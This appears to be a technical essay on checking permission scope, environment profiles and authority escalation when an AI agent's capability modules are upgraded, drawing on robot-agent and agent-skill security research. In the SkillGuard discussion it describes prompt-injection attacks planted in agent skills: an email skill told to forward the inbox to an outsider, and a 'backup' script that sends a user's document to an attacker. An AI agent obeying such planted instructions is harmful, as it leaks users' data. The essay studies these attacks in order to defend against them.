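# Permission Scope, Environment Profiles and Authority Escalation: Checking New Versions of AI Capability Modules

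## Capability modules, their versions and their authority

A capability module is a replaceable, versioned unit of function that an AI agent can call, such as a robot's grasping skill or an external tool that a software agent uses to search files or send mail. Because the module is separate from the agent, developers can improve it without rebuilding anything else, and the agent keeps calling it by the same name. The new version may do the job better, but it may also need wider access than the old one or use its existing access in new ways.

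Before the agent starts to call a new version, three checks can establish how much power the version brings. The permission scope check tests whether the rights the version requests are within current policy. The environment-profile admissibility check tests whether the version suits the setting where it will run, since a version fit for a simulator may be unfit for a workspace that a robot shares with people. The authority escalation check compares the new version with the one that operators have already approved. *Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) combines these checks as parts of a compatibility test for robot skills, but it gives each little more than a phrase, so much of the working detail has to come from older research on access control.

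### Modules, manifests and versions

The module comes from an earlier design by the same group, *AEROS* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026). *AEROS* describes a robot with exactly one persistent agent, which keeps the memory and makes every decision. The robot's abilities come in installable packages called Embodied Capability Modules. Each module contains skills, which are executable units with typed inputs and outputs, along with any models or tool adapters the skills need. The agent picks a skill, and a separate runtime layer runs it or blocks it.

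Each package also includes a manifest, a machine-readable statement of the module's interface, permissions, dependencies and intended environments. A permission is a right to perform a stated operation on a stated resource, such as closing the gripper or reading a camera. In the prototype for *Governed Capability Evolution*, the manifest also holds a version number, the module's entry points and the data the system needs to restore an earlier version. Qin and colleagues describe the manifest as a declarative document in the style of JSON, a common data format, rather than executable code. A checker can therefore read it without running the module, but the manifest does not itself make the code comply with what it declares.

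In *AEROS*, Qin and colleagues treat the permission entries in a manifest as declarations rather than grants. The runtime interprets them under whatever policy is in force, so one installation may give a module direct use of the arm and another may withhold it, with no change to the module. Before installation, their toolchain checks a package for missing parts, inconsistent dependencies and faulty interfaces. The listed checks do not include whether the permissions have grown since the last version.

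How new versions arise is the subject of a companion paper. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Without Losing Identity*, write a module at version $k$ as

$$c^{(k)} = (\theta^{(k)}, I_c, O_c, \phi_c),$$

where $\theta^{(k)}$ stands for the parts that learning can change (network weights, program code or a prompt), $I_c$ and $O_c$ for the input and output interfaces, and $\phi_c$ for a description of what the module does. Reinforcement learning can produce the next version, as can imitation of human demonstrations, or a language model that reads records of failures and rewrites the code. The agent stays fixed, and all improvement goes through the modules. In simulated tabletop tasks the success rate rose from 32.4% to 91.3% over 20 rounds of this, which explains why anyone would want a robot that keeps replacing its own skills.

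A candidate is a version that this process has produced but the agent does not yet use. The active version is the one the agent currently calls. The runtime tests a candidate on recent tasks that were not used in the learning process, and replaces the active version with it if it reaches a minimum level of performance. A registry keeps the old version in case the new one performs poorly.

Only $\theta$ has a version number in the formula. The interfaces and the description stay the same across versions, and permissions do not appear, so the formula cannot record that version 5 needs more access than version 4. The release rule has the same gap, since it will accept a candidate that succeeds more often by pressing harder. For safety, Qin and colleagues relied not on the release rule but on the runtime layer, which tests every action against fixed constraints such as force limits and workspace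 boundaries.

### A decision at each action and a decision at replacement

In these papers, "policy" means a set of declared constraints that the runtime enforces: permissions, safety bounds and resource limits. (In reinforcement learning, the same word means a rule for choosing actions.) The policy in *AEROS*, written $\Pi$, filters single actions. If the agent proposes an action $a_t$ that breaks no constraints, $\Pi(a_t) = a_t$ and the action goes ahead unchanged. If it breaks any constraint, $\Pi(a_t) = \bot$ and the runtime blocks it. The prototype first regulates which sensors, actuators and communication channels a module may use, and then how far a permitted action may go, for instance how fast or how often. In a test with 1,800 valid and invalid requests, the guard blocked every invalid one and let every valid one through. Qin and colleagues point out that this result was certain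 in advance, because a rule engine applies its rules. How well the guard works therefore depends on the rules, which apply to single actions. A further paper from the group, *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), extends control to the monitoring, interruption and recovery of actions, but it still concerns the execution of what the robot already has installed.

*Governed Capability Evolution* gives an example of what such a guard can miss. A grasping module is updated from version 1.2 to version 1.3 and succeeds more often, but it grips with 40% more force and no longer checks its alignment with the object before closing. Each grasp passes the runtime guard, because the force stays below the hard safety limit and the alignment check was optional. But the anomaly rate rises from 0.05 to 0.18, and the robot recovers less well from failed grasps because the rollback procedure relied on the alignment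 check. Qin and colleagues add that the staged rollouts common for web services would promote this version, because they would show faster grasps and fewer errors.

Operators set a hard limit according to what the robot and its surroundings can withstand, and they may have good reasons to leave room under it. A tighter limit would have stopped version 1.3 at its first grasp, but if operators lowered the limit each time to what the last version used, the runtime policy would become a record of old versions. That record is useful, but it belongs in a comparison that someone can read before the robot moves, when deciding whether to replace the old version.

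The example supports the three checks on permissions and authority less than one might expect. In Qin and colleagues' account, a comparison of behaviour and a recovery test expose the problem with the new version. Their policy check misses it because the new version stays within policy and requests no new right. The example supports making a decision when a module is replaced, but it does not show how much of that decision can rest on what the module declares.

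The two decisions differ in what they have to work with. The runtime rules on one call, in the state of the moment, and in the *AEROS* prototype it takes less than a hundredth of a millisecond to do so. The decision at replacement covers every later call. It can wait for tests, and it has the old version at hand for comparison. Its possible results are also richer than a yes or a no. Qin and colleagues define an upgrade function

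$$\mathcal{U}(\hat{c}^{(k+1)}, c^{(k)}, \Pi_t, \Gamma_t)$$

that takes the candidate $\hat{c}^{(k+1)}$, the active version $c^{(k)}$, the policy and a context $\Gamma_t$. It may reject the candidate or activate it. It may send it to a sandbox run, which is a test in isolation, or to a shadow run, in which the candidate receives live inputs but does not control what happens. It may also allow a tentative activation that depends on a ready way back or on a supervisor's review. The runtime guard stays in place through all of this, and an activated version remains subject to it at every action.

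### Policy, governance context and policy compatibility

The context $\Gamma_t$ makes the verdict on a candidate version depend on where it will run. Qin and colleagues describe the system at time $t$ as $(\mathcal{A}, \mathcal{C}_t, \Pi_t, \Gamma_t)$, where $\mathcal{A}$ is the agent, $\mathcal{C}_t$ its set of active modules, $\Pi_t$ the policy and $\Gamma_t$ the governance context, which comprises the deployment profile, an authority state and the constraints of the environment. A deployment profile, or environment profile, is a named setting with its own limits and approval rules. The paper uses one for simulation, a stricter one for a real robot and the strictest for a workspace shared with people. A candidate may therefore be acceptable in simulation but not in a shared workspace. Because approval depends on the policy and context as well as the version, operators must have the version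 checked again if they move the robot or rewrite the policy.

To make the upgrade decision possible, the paper also gives each version a fuller description than the companion paper did:

$$c = (I_c, O_c, \phi_c, P_c, B_c, R_c, D_c).$$

The interfaces remain, and $\phi_c$ now also covers the form a call must take. $P_c$ is the permission profile, which now belongs to a version and can change with it. $B_c$ summarises behaviour in past runs, using figures such as success rate, number of retries and frequency of anomalies. $R_c$ states how the system can stop the module safely or return to an earlier version, and $D_c$ holds deployment data, including the version number, dependencies and intended environments.

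Qin and colleagues test a candidate's interface, behavioural, recovery and policy compatibility. Policy compatibility consists of permission scope, policy coverage, environment-profile admissibility and authority escalation. In the prototype, the policy checker compares the candidate's permission scope, actuator access, environment tags and declared resource use with the active rules. Most of these appear in a manifest.

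Policy coverage, the only part for which the paper supplies a measure, is the share of a candidate's reachable execution modes that the active policy constrains. If a module can operate in ten ways and the policy has rules for nine, coverage is 0.9. The candidate passes only if coverage exceeds a set threshold and the rules cover every high-risk mode, so this module fails if the tenth mode is high-risk. The measure requires a list of the reachable modes, which nobody can write with confidence for a learned controller. Low coverage is as much a fault in the policy as in the module, and operators can often fix it by writing more rules. The other parts concern the module's own power, including how much it requests, where it may use it, and how far that exceeds what came before.

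Qin and colleagues write policy compatibility as a function of the candidate, the policy and the context, $\kappa_P = \text{COMPAT}_P(\hat{c}^{(k+1)}, \Pi_t, \Gamma_t)$. This formula omits the active version, which their formulas for interface and recovery include. A test of permission scope does not need the active version, but a test of authority escalation must compare the candidate's authority with that of an earlier version. The omission may be only a slip, since they say elsewhere in the paper that the policy check compares the candidate's footprint with that of the active version. They may instead have meant the authority state inside $\Gamma_t$ to hold the earlier version's record, though they do not define that state further. A working check needs the baseline, the approved version against which it measures the candidate, as an explicit input.

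### Permission and authority

The check should also distinguish a module's permissions from its authority, because the two can differ. The distinction is old in computer security. *Paradigm Regained*, by Miller and Shapiro, defines permission as what a program may do to the objects it can reach directly, and authority as all the effects it can cause, including those it causes through other programs it may interact with. In the paper's example, Alice may read a password file and Bob may not. If Alice may send messages to Bob, and sends him copies of the text, Bob can in effect read the file. Nobody has broken a rule, and a list of Bob's permissions does not include the file. His authority comes partly from the arrangement of permissions (Alice's right to read the file and her right to write to Bob) and partly from how Alice behaves.

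The same pattern occurs in robots. A grasping module that only has permission to send requests to a motion planner has no permission over the arm's motors, but it does have authority over them as long as the planner carries out its requests.

Miller and Shapiro study object-capabilities, and "capability" has a different meaning in their field than in "capability module". It is a reference to an object that includes the right to use that object. Programs in an object-capability system can affect one another only through such references, which makes it much easier to trace what each program can do.

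How a program receives its inputs can change the authority it needs, even when its task stays the same. Miller and Shapiro compare two Unix commands that copy a file. The command `cp foo.txt bar.txt` gives the program two names, and to turn names into files the program must be able to open any file its user can open. With `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the command shell opens both files first and passes them in, so the program needs access to only those two. Both commands produce the same result on disk. If a new version of a file tool switched from the second design to the first, checking its output would not reveal that it now needed access to all the user's files.

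Miller developed these ideas in his doctoral thesis, *Robust Composition* (2006), which examines the damage that separately written programs can do to one another when combined. The thesis defined permission and authority informally. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016), which Miller co-wrote, then proposed formal definitions based on a small object-oriented language. Among other things, these definitions distinguish what an object can affect now from what it may come to affect as the program runs.

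Koepe (2019), in *Object-Capability as a Means of Permission and Authority in Software Systems*, illustrates the definitions with a program of four objects. Object *a* holds a number. Object *b* has a reference to *a*, and its method `inc` adds one to the number. Object *c* also has a reference to *a*, but its `inc` does nothing. Object *d* has a reference only to *b*, and its `inc` calls the `inc` of *b*. So *b* has both permission and authority over *a*. Object *c* has permission without authority, because it may reach *a* but nothing in its code changes the number. Object *d* has authority without permission, because it can change the number in *a* without holding a reference to *a*.

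Suppose a developer extends Koepe's program, which does not involve upgrades, by shipping the code of *b* as the next version of *c*. The new version holds the same reference to *a*, so a comparison of the two permission lists would find no difference, yet it can change a number that the old version never changed. Any object that may call *c* can then change that number indirectly.

Whether a checker detects this growth in authority depends on how much it takes into account. Miller and Shapiro distinguish a bound on authority based only on the arrangement of permissions from a tighter bound that also considers what some of the programs do. The first bound is cautious because it assumes that every program is hostile. It would therefore show no growth when *c* is upgraded, since it already included everything that the old version's reference to *a* made possible. The tighter bound would show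 the change, but someone has to analyse code or observe behaviour to obtain it. Being more cautious about a single version can thus make a check less sensitive to changes between versions, and whoever designs a check for escalation has to decide how to balance the two.

Permissions alone are easy to compare. Let $C$ be the set of operation–resource pairs that the approved version holds, and $C'$ the set that the candidate requests. The candidate requests nothing new exactly when $C' \subseteq C$. *Full Provenance on the COSS Causal Axis* (2026) applies the same ordering to authority. When the pairs come from two manifests, the test compares only the direct rights that the developers declared. It misses authority that a module gains through other components or through new code that uses an old permission.

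### An invented upgrade

An invented example shows how the checks can disagree about the same version. The active version of a robot arm's grasping module is 1.2. Its manifest gives a maximum grip force of 20 newtons (N) and lists two environments: simulation and a fenced cell that keeps people away from the arm. The manifest for the candidate, version 1.3, raises the maximum to 28 N and adds a third environment, a space the robot shares with people. Policy allows up to 30 N in the fenced cell and 20 N near people.

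In the fenced cell, version 1.3 passes the permission scope check because 28 N is within the 30 N limit. It is not permitted near people because 28 N exceeds the 20 N limit there, and the manifest entry does not change this because it is only a request. Version 1.3 also has more authority than the baseline, version 1.2. It can grip with up to 8 N more, and it requests use in a setting for which nobody had approved version 1.2.

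Version 1.3 also increases the arm's maximum grip force in the fenced cell, where it stays within every limit. An operator who checked only the policy would enable it there and might never learn that the arm can now grip 40% harder. The increase is the same as in the example from Qin and colleagues, but here both manifests list the force, so a checker can find the change by comparing two numbers.

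## Permission scope: does the candidate ask for more than policy allows?

The permission scope check needs only the candidate's manifest and the policy for the given setting. It doesn't require running the module or seeing its code, so it can come before the slower tests. Qin and colleagues tested the prototype for *Governed Capability Evolution* in a simple simulated environment, where the compatibility check took 0.06 milliseconds per candidate and a sandbox run took about 3 milliseconds.

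Their paper gives no rule for deciding permission scope, but a companion paper comes closer. *ECM Contracts* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) attaches to each module a contract that covers its interface, behaviour, resource needs, permissions, recovery and version compatibility. One condition for installing a module is that policy allows every permission the module requests. Checking this means comparing the set of requested permissions with the set of allowed ones, and the work is in building the two sets so that they can be meaningfully compared.

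### From manifest entries to sets of calls

The checker starts by reading the permission entries. In *ECM Contracts*, these can cover physical behaviour (the zones a robot may enter, how close it may come to people, how much force it may use), data, network access and risky operations such as irreversible actions. A contract can also require auditing, such as logging. Physical permissions have no counterpart in ordinary software, and checking them can expose a problem that comparing data types would miss. In the paper's example, a robot brings a medical instrument to a clinician. Its modules exchange the right types of message, but the handover module has to work within half a metre of a person, and policy allows the robot only to drive along corridors.

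The contract format makes the physical permissions field required and the data permissions field optional, so a checker needs a rule for contracts that omit data permissions. The safe rule is to give those modules no data access.

The next step is to put the entries in a common form, because two developers may use different names for one operation and the policy may use a third. *SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) does this for agent skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that a language-model agent loads for a particular kind of task. It translates each tool call into a name from a fixed vocabulary, so one policy can serve agents whose tools have different names. A manifest entry combines such a name with an effect (allow, ask the user or deny) and optional limits, such as a restriction to files in the current workspace.

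For the scope check, an entry needs an operation $o$, a resource $r$ and a set $L$ of permitted arguments. It then stands for a set of possible calls:

$$[\![(o, r, L)]\!] = \{(o, r, x) : x \in L\}.$$

Let $\text{Perm}(\hat{c})$ be the union of these sets over all entries in the candidate's manifest, and let $\text{Allowed}(\Pi_t, \Gamma_t)$ be the set of calls that the policy allows in the current context. The candidate meets the permission scope condition when

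$$\text{Perm}(\hat{c}) \subseteq \text{Allowed}(\Pi_t, \Gamma_t).$$

The condition compares calls because comparing entries fails when their limits differ. If a manifest requests grip force up to 28 N and the policy allows up to 30 N, the policy has no matching entry, but it allows every grip the manifest requests, so the inclusion holds. The checker also subtracts the policy's prohibitions before it compares. If a policy allows a module to read everything in a workspace except a folder of passwords, a request to read the whole workspace fails, even if the module would never open that folder.

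Limits given as numbers or folders are easier to compare than limits given as text patterns. *SkillGuard* manifests, for example, can exclude shell commands by regular expression, a notation for such patterns. Checking whether one pattern covers another can take a very long time, and for some richer pattern languages no general method exists. If a checker cannot show that the requested permissions fall within policy, it should treat the condition as unmet and refer the case to a person.

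### The four outcomes

A candidate that fails the inclusion test may still be allowed. The policy checker built by Qin and colleagues returns one of four results: allow under the current profile, allow under a restricted profile, allow only with approval, or reject. They do not give a formal condition for each result, but the inclusion test suggests one for each if the policy separates calls that are allowed freely from calls that need a person's approval. $\text{Allowed}$ is then the union of the two groups.

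- Allow under the current profile: the policy freely allows every requested call.
- Allow only with approval: every requested call lies within $\text{Allowed}$, but at least one needs a person's agreement.
- Allow under a restricted profile: some requested calls lie outside $\text{Allowed}$, but the candidate can run in a safer setting that allows all of them, or can do its job here with fewer rights.
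- Reject: neither restriction gives a usable module.

Operators can run a candidate with fewer rights by granting only $\text{Perm}(\hat{c}) \cap \text{Allowed}(\Pi_t, \Gamma_t)$. This keeps the module within policy, but its developer may never have tried it in that configuration. For example, a grasping module tuned for 28 N may drop objects at 20 N, so operators should test each module under the limits they mean to impose.

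Approvals also need limits. When a user of *SkillGuard* approves an action for the rest of a session, the system copies the limits of the entry that triggered the prompt into the new grant. The user then sees fewer prompts, and the skill gains no access beyond that entry. An approval at deployment should work the same way and record the exact requests the supervisor agreed to.

### Version 1.4 of the grasping module

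For the invented grasping module, the result depends on the setting. Version 1.3 requests a grip force of up to 28 N and sends its movements to a motion planner, which rejects unsafe paths and speeds. Version 1.4 requests the same grip force but also requests permission to command the arm's motors directly, because its developer wants faster corrections during a grasp. Suppose the policy sets no force limit in simulation. Suppose it also allows direct motor commands without approval in simulation, only with approval in the fenced cell, and never near people.

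| | Simulation | Fenced cell | Space shared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grip force up to 28 N | allowed | allowed (limit 30 N) | too high (limit 20 N) |
| Requests to the motion planner | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Direct motor commands | allowed | approval needed | forbidden |
| Result for version 1.3 | allow | allow | restrict to the fenced cell, or to 20 N after a test |
| Result for version 1.4 | allow | allow only with approval | restrict to the fenced cell, with approval |

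In the shared space, version 1.4 could still run if operators withheld the motor commands and it could fall back on the planner. The table assumes that it cannot. In the fenced cell, the check cannot determine whether faster corrections justify losing the planner's refusals, but it does require the supervisor to decide before the arm moves.

Qin and colleagues tested their prototype on 24 faulty candidates, six of which requested wider permissions, such as direct access to actuators instead of mediated commands. The screening stopped all six and accepted all 18 harmless candidates. The researchers planted the faults themselves, and they attribute the high detection rate for permission faults to the mismatch being explicit in the manifest. The result therefore shows that a checker can act reliably on requests stated in the manifest.

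### When the same words cover different rights

The inclusion test can give the wrong result if the names it compares are imprecise, and wildcards are the clearest example. *SkillGuard* accepts entries such as `file.*`, which covers every operation on files, and a bare `*`, which covers everything. The checker has to expand a wildcard into the operations it currently covers before comparing it. It should also store the expanded list, because the wildcard's meaning can change. If engineers add an operation that releases the gripper's brake, a request for `gripper.*` in an existing manifest will cover it, although nobody has edited the manifest. A wildcard in the policy is more dangerous, because the policy will then allow the new operation before anyone has considered it.

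Coarse permission names cause the same problem, but it is harder to notice. The sample manifest for a navigation module in *ECM Contracts* has two permission entries, `motion_permission: true` and `restricted_zone_access: false`. If the grasping module's manifests used this vocabulary, versions 1.3 and 1.4 would both declare `motion_permission: true`. The manifests would not show the switch from planner requests to motor commands, and version 1.4 would pass in the fenced cell without anyone's approval.

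A broad vocabulary does not solve this problem. Pan and colleagues tested theirs on 1,260 skills from a public marketplace, the ten most popular and ten random ones in each of 63 categories. Two researchers marked every instruction to act on a resource and noted the resource without consulting the vocabulary. They found such instructions in 784 skills, and 1,407 of the 1,408 resources they noted fitted one of the vocabulary's 21 existing types. But one of those types, `EXTERNAL_API`, covers any outside service, whether it returns weather reports or moves money.

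An experiment with malicious skills gives an idea of how many attacks can still succeed when permission names are coarse. Pan and colleagues used 50 skills from a public benchmark, each with a safe version and two altered ones. One altered version blended a malicious instruction into the normal workflow, and the other inserted it bluntly. *SkillGuard* enforced the manifest of the safe version, so the set-up resembles an upgrade that changes the content but not the manifest. Across three agents and 150 runs for each type of attack, successful attacks fell from 53 to 31 with the blended instruction and from 55 to 27 with the blunt one. The researchers automatically approved every request that a manifest declared, and a careful user might have stopped more attacks.

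Many of the attacks that got through needed only the declared permissions. One instructed an email skill to forward the whole inbox to an outside address. Forwarding mail takes the same two permissions as sending it, and the skill had both. Pan and colleagues recommend finer limits on network permissions, such as a list of allowed domains. That would stop a skill from posting data to an unknown server, but probably not this attack, because the forwarded mail can go through the same trusted mail service as any other. Here it would be more useful to limit an argument of the call, either who may receive mail or how many messages may go out at once.

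Finer limits mean more work for developers, who must write them, and for operators, who must review every change to them. They also cannot block every harmful edit. Another attack replaced politically sensitive words in a document that the skill was allowed to edit, and no set of permissions could block that edit while allowing the one the user wanted.

Two identical permissions can also give access to different data. In *Agent-First Tool APIs*, Pan and Hou (2026) describe a business system with 85 tools in which software agents act on behalf of staff. They argue that traditional access control merges "what can I do" with "what can I see", and that a system run by agents should separate them. A matrix $M \in \{0,1\}^{|R| \times |T|}$ records which tools each role may use, with an entry of 1 if a role in $R$ may use a tool in $T$. The system controls visibility separately, filtering data by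 a hierarchy of tenant (the customer company), brand, store and user. A manager of Store A who calls `ticket.search` gets only Store A's tickets, although the tool can search all of them.

The entry `ticket.search` does not fully describe a candidate version's right. Suppose the old version ran under a store manager's account and the new one will run under an account for the whole brand. Both manifests contain the same entry, so a check that compares only tools accepts both, but the new version can read every store's tickets. The comparison must also cover the data the account can reach, so the resource $r$ should specify "tickets of Store A" or "tickets of the brand". Operators often choose the account when they install a module, so the manifest may not contain this information, in which case the checker must take it from the context $\Gamma_t$.

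How much data a call affects can matter, as well as who owns it. In the system Pan and Hou describe, a call that affects more than ten items is rated one risk level higher, and calls with high enough risk must wait for approval. A check before activation cannot determine how many items later calls will affect, so it can only require the manifest to include a maximum, which becomes part of $L$.

Plain inclusion also does not cover combinations of permissions. For modules that work in sequence, Qin and colleagues require that the policy can grant the union of their permissions. If $\text{Allowed}$ is a fixed set, this adds nothing to checking each module separately, because a union of subsets of $\text{Allowed}$ is also a subset of $\text{Allowed}$. The requirement is useful only when the policy restricts which permissions may be used together, for example by letting a robot read users' data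 or use the network, but not both in one task. The checker must evaluate such rules on the candidate together with all the modules that will run with it.

### Where the permission lists come from

All of this depends on a list of permissions, which can include permissions the module doesn't need or omit ones it does. Let $D$ be the permissions that a manifest declares and $N$ those that the module needs for its stated task. Over-granting is $D \setminus N$, and it lowers precision, $|D \cap N| / |D|$. Omission is $N \setminus D$, and it lowers recall, $|D \cap N| / |N|$. An unneeded permission may cause the module to fail the scope check, while omitting a needed one makes the check easier to pass, because a shorter list fits more easily within policy.

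In the robot papers, the developer writes the list, and none of them measures how well developers do it. In *ECM Contracts*, Qin and colleagues reconstructed contracts for existing robot software from its published interfaces and tested whether the contracts would have predicted integration failures that others had documented. The contracts predicted 10 of 32 failures in one collection and 10 of 16 in another. Neither collection contained a documented failure that arose from permissions when modules were combined, so these figures are no evidence for the permission part. The researchers call that part "forward-looking" and justify it with safety standards and existing access-control tools for robots.

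The manifests in the *SkillGuard* experiment came from the researchers as well. Two of them independently read each safe skill, ran it if they wished, and selected its permissions. Their agreement was high (Cohen's kappa of 0.91, where 1 is perfect). The length of the permission lists is less clear, because Pan and colleagues report 171 entries in total and an average of 7.4 per skill, which would fit about 23 skills rather than 50.

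Even these careful manifests seem to have had omissions. In the runs with a blended-in attack, the agent Codex CLI completed the legitimate task in 40 of 41 cases without *SkillGuard* and in 32 of 41 with it. Pan and colleagues suggest that the system may have blocked legitimate steps whose permissions were missing from the manifest. With the same manifests, the other two agents completed as many tasks with *SkillGuard* as without it. If this explanation is right, the permissions a skill needs depend partly on which agent runs it, so a manifest that is complete for one agent may be incomplete for another.

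A third possibility is to infer the list from a module's instructions. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) does this for a related problem, in which a main agent gives parts of a task to subagents and must decide which tools and files each one gets. The paper argues that a log of past runs shows which files an agent opened but not which ones it needed, while the written procedure in a skill states what each step requires. This argument also applies to manifests, even though a manifest covers the whole life of a version and a subagent's permissions last for only one subtask.

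The method uses a language model to turn a skill into a concrete task with a step-by-step procedure. A teacher agent that can see the procedure carries out the task and gives each subagent an explicit list of tools and files. Acting separately as judge, the same language model then evaluates the result without seeing the procedure. On a sample of 100 runs, a different model agreed with 91% of its verdicts. Of 4,413 runs, 2,871 passed, and 129 of the recorded failures involved access to protected files. The researchers trained smaller models on the successful runs with the procedures removed, so these models had to work out the permissions from the task alone.

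On a benchmark for managing subagents, training raised the precision of the larger of two models from 59.9% to 73.3% for tools, and from 35.4% to 59.5% for files and folders. The share of tasks it completed also rose, from 45.0% to 56.6%. The smaller model improved too, but its precision for files and folders reached only 43.9%. Learning to finish tasks evidently does not teach an agent to limit access. When the larger model was trained on general collaboration or tool-use data instead, its precision for files and folders fell to 22.4% and 24.1% with the two data sets tested.

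If precision has its usual meaning here, about two fifths of the file access that the best model granted was still unnecessary. The benchmark does not score whether models omit necessary permissions. The rise in completed tasks suggests that tighter grants did not often deprive subagents of access they needed, but this evidence is indirect. *From Procedures to Permissions* cites AuthBench, a benchmark by Yan and colleagues, on which coding agents often omitted necessary permissions as well as granting unnecessary ones.

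These error rates make an inferred list too unreliable to replace the manifest, but a reviewer could compare the two and ask the developer about every permission that appears in only one. This would catch honest mistakes better than deception, because the developer usually writes the instructions too. In the *SkillGuard* experiment, one altered skill told the agent to run a "backup" script that sent the user's document to an attacker. A method that trusts the instructions would conclude that the skill needs network access.

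### A judgement on what the manifest declares

The prototype for *ECM Contracts* assumes that manifests are truthful, and the permission scope check depends on that assumption, however precise its vocabulary. Suppose version 1.4 of the grasping module arrives with the manifest of version 1.3, but its code sends commands straight to the motors. The check then gives the same results as for version 1.3, including permission to run in the fenced cell without approval.

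A runtime that blocks every undeclared call, as *SkillGuard* does for tool calls, would stop this version at its first motor command, but only if every route to the motors passes through the runtime and the name of the permission distinguishes a motor command from a planner request. The scope check cannot establish either condition because it uses only the list that came with the module.

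## Environment-profile admissibility: where may the candidate run?

A module that requests only the rights policy allows may still be unsuitable for a particular environment. Its developer may have tested it only in simulation, or it may retry failed grasps too often for a room with people in it. The environment-profile admissibility check detects such mismatches by comparing the environment profile in force with the developer's intended environments, which are listed in the manifest, and with what is known about the module.

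Qin and colleagues name this check without giving a rule for it. A workable rule has three conditions. Let $e$ be the profile in force and $\text{Env}(\hat{c})$ the set of environments in the candidate's manifest. Let $q_i(\hat{c})$ be the properties that profiles limit, such as grip force, number of retries or rate of anomalies in tests, and let $\lambda_i(e)$ be the limit on each. Finally, let $F_e$ be the safeguards that the profile requires, such as a tested way back to the previous version, and $F(\hat{c})$ the safeguards that the candidate has. The candidate is admissible under $e$ when

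$$e \in \text{Env}(\hat{c}), \qquad q_i(\hat{c}) \le \lambda_i(e) \text{ for every } i, \qquad F_e \subseteq F(\hat{c}).$$

The developer controls the first condition, and the operator sets the limits and safeguards in the other two, so neither can approve an environment alone. Some limits, such as grip force, also appear in the permission scope check, and the checker can reuse that result. An anomaly rate can be measured only in test runs, so part of the verdict has to wait for them.

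A module may also require certain conditions in the environment where it runs. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* gives a sample manifest for a grasping module with the entry `env_profile: [sim, real_requires_guard]`. The second tag combines a place (a real robot) with a condition (a guard). A checker that looks for the exact name `real` will not find it, and one that reads only the first half of the tag will let the module run without the guard. It is safer to record the place and the condition in separate fields. If a manifest lists no environments, the module should stay in the sandbox.

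A candidate that lists more environments is also requesting more authority. In their catalogue of faulty upgrades, Qin and colleagues count a request for a wider environment scope than policy covers as permission expansion.

### The three profiles

The profiles come from *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, which makes the policy a function of the setting:

$$\Pi_t = \Pi(\mathcal{E}, \mathcal{O}, \mathcal{H}).$$

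Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the environment profile, $\mathcal{O}$ the organisation's rules and $\mathcal{H}$ the arrangement of human authority, such as who may approve or interrupt an action. Changing the profile changes the policy but not the agent or its modules. The earlier paper uses the profiles to control single actions, and *Governed Capability Evolution* extends them to new module versions.

| Profile | Rules for actions | Rules for new versions |
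|---|---|---|
| Simulation | relaxed force limits, no human approval, more tolerance during recovery | loose motion limits, no approval, widest range of candidates |
| Strict runtime (a real robot) | tighter motion limits, limits that suit the hardware, rollback required | fewer retries and anomalies, activation preferably tied to rollback |
| Human-shared | approval for some actions, restricted movement zones, quicker interruption | approval for riskier candidates, faster demotion, narrowest range of candidates |

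The earlier paper also includes a testing profile with extra logging and compulsory audit records. The later paper omits this profile. Unlike the other profiles, it doesn't specify the robot's surroundings, since a robot under test may be in an empty cell or among people. An operator who selects it must therefore still specify which physical limits apply.

Neither paper gives figures for the force, speed or retry limits in a profile. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* suggests that safety specialists could write them, or that operators could derive them from standards for industrial and care robots or refine them from records of past decisions. Two workspaces with the same profile name may therefore have different limits. A verdict should record the limits the checker used as well as the profile name.

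The same paper has some evidence that rules need to depend on the setting. In 1,000 simulated trials, which included 499 unauthorised actions, fixed rules applied before execution blocked 59.5% of those actions and the full system blocked 96.2%. The fixed rules detected missing permissions but not violations that depended on context, such as entering a forbidden zone. The researchers also attribute the 19 actions that got past the full system to context, giving the example of an installed module that the agent invokes outside its permitted profile. These results concern single actions, but a check on new versions has to make the same distinctions.

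### Two versions in three settings

The invented grasping module can fail the check in two ways. Suppose the fenced cell uses the strict runtime profile and the shared space uses the human-shared profile, with the same force limits as before. Suppose also that the profiles limit how often the arm may retry a failed grasp, and that both profiles for real robots require a tested rollback to an earlier version. Version 1.2 grips with up to 20 N and retries once, while version 1.3 grips with up to 28 N and retries up to three times. Both have a tested rollback.

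| | Simulation | Fenced cell | Space shared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force limit | none | 30 N | 20 N |
| Retry limit | none | 3 | 1 |
| Version 1.2 | admissible | admissible | not admissible: missing from the manifest |
| Version 1.3 | admissible | admissible | not admissible: too much force, too many retries |

Version 1.2 would pass the permission scope check in the shared space, because 20 N is exactly the limit there. It fails the environment-profile check because its developer never listed that environment. The developer may have had a reason unrelated to the numerical limits. For example, the module may close the gripper without checking for a hand between the fingers. To use version 1.2 near people, operators need new tests and a new manifest from the developer.

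The developer of version 1.3 did list the shared space, but the module exceeds two limits. Limiting its force to 20 N after a test, as suggested in the permission scope check, is no longer enough. Operators would also have to limit it to one retry and test it with both restrictions at once, because a weaker grip will probably fail more often and the module would have fewer chances to try again.

### An experiment across profiles

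Qin and colleagues also tested whether their system's verdicts vary with the profile, running it under each of the three profiles with five random seeds. Under every profile it caught all the faulty candidates, and no version it activated led to unsafe execution. A figure labelled FAR rose from 54.4% in simulation to 58.9% under the strict runtime profile and 64.4% under the human-shared profile. Task success fell from 77.3% to 75.4%.

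The paper defines FAR, the "false accept rate", as the share of faulty candidates that the system activates. By that definition, the system activated more than half of the faulty candidates while detecting all of them, and it activated the largest share under the profile for work near people. Both figures could be correct if the system activated faulty versions and quickly rolled them back, because one of the paper's definitions of detection includes early rollbacks. But Qin and colleagues instead attribute the rise in FAR to stricter profiles rejecting more candidates, including some benign ones.

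Elsewhere in the paper, FAR has both meanings. For a system that accepts every candidate without checks, one table gives a FAR of 0% and another gives 100%. The first figure is correct if FAR is the share of good candidates that the system refused, and the second if it is the share of faulty candidates that it accepted.

The first meaning fits the reported rates better. If Qin and colleagues used the same 18 benign and 24 faulty candidates as in their screening experiment, five seeds give 90 benign and 120 faulty candidates. The three rates then match 49, 53 and 58 out of 90 to the last decimal, but none of them equals a whole number out of 120.

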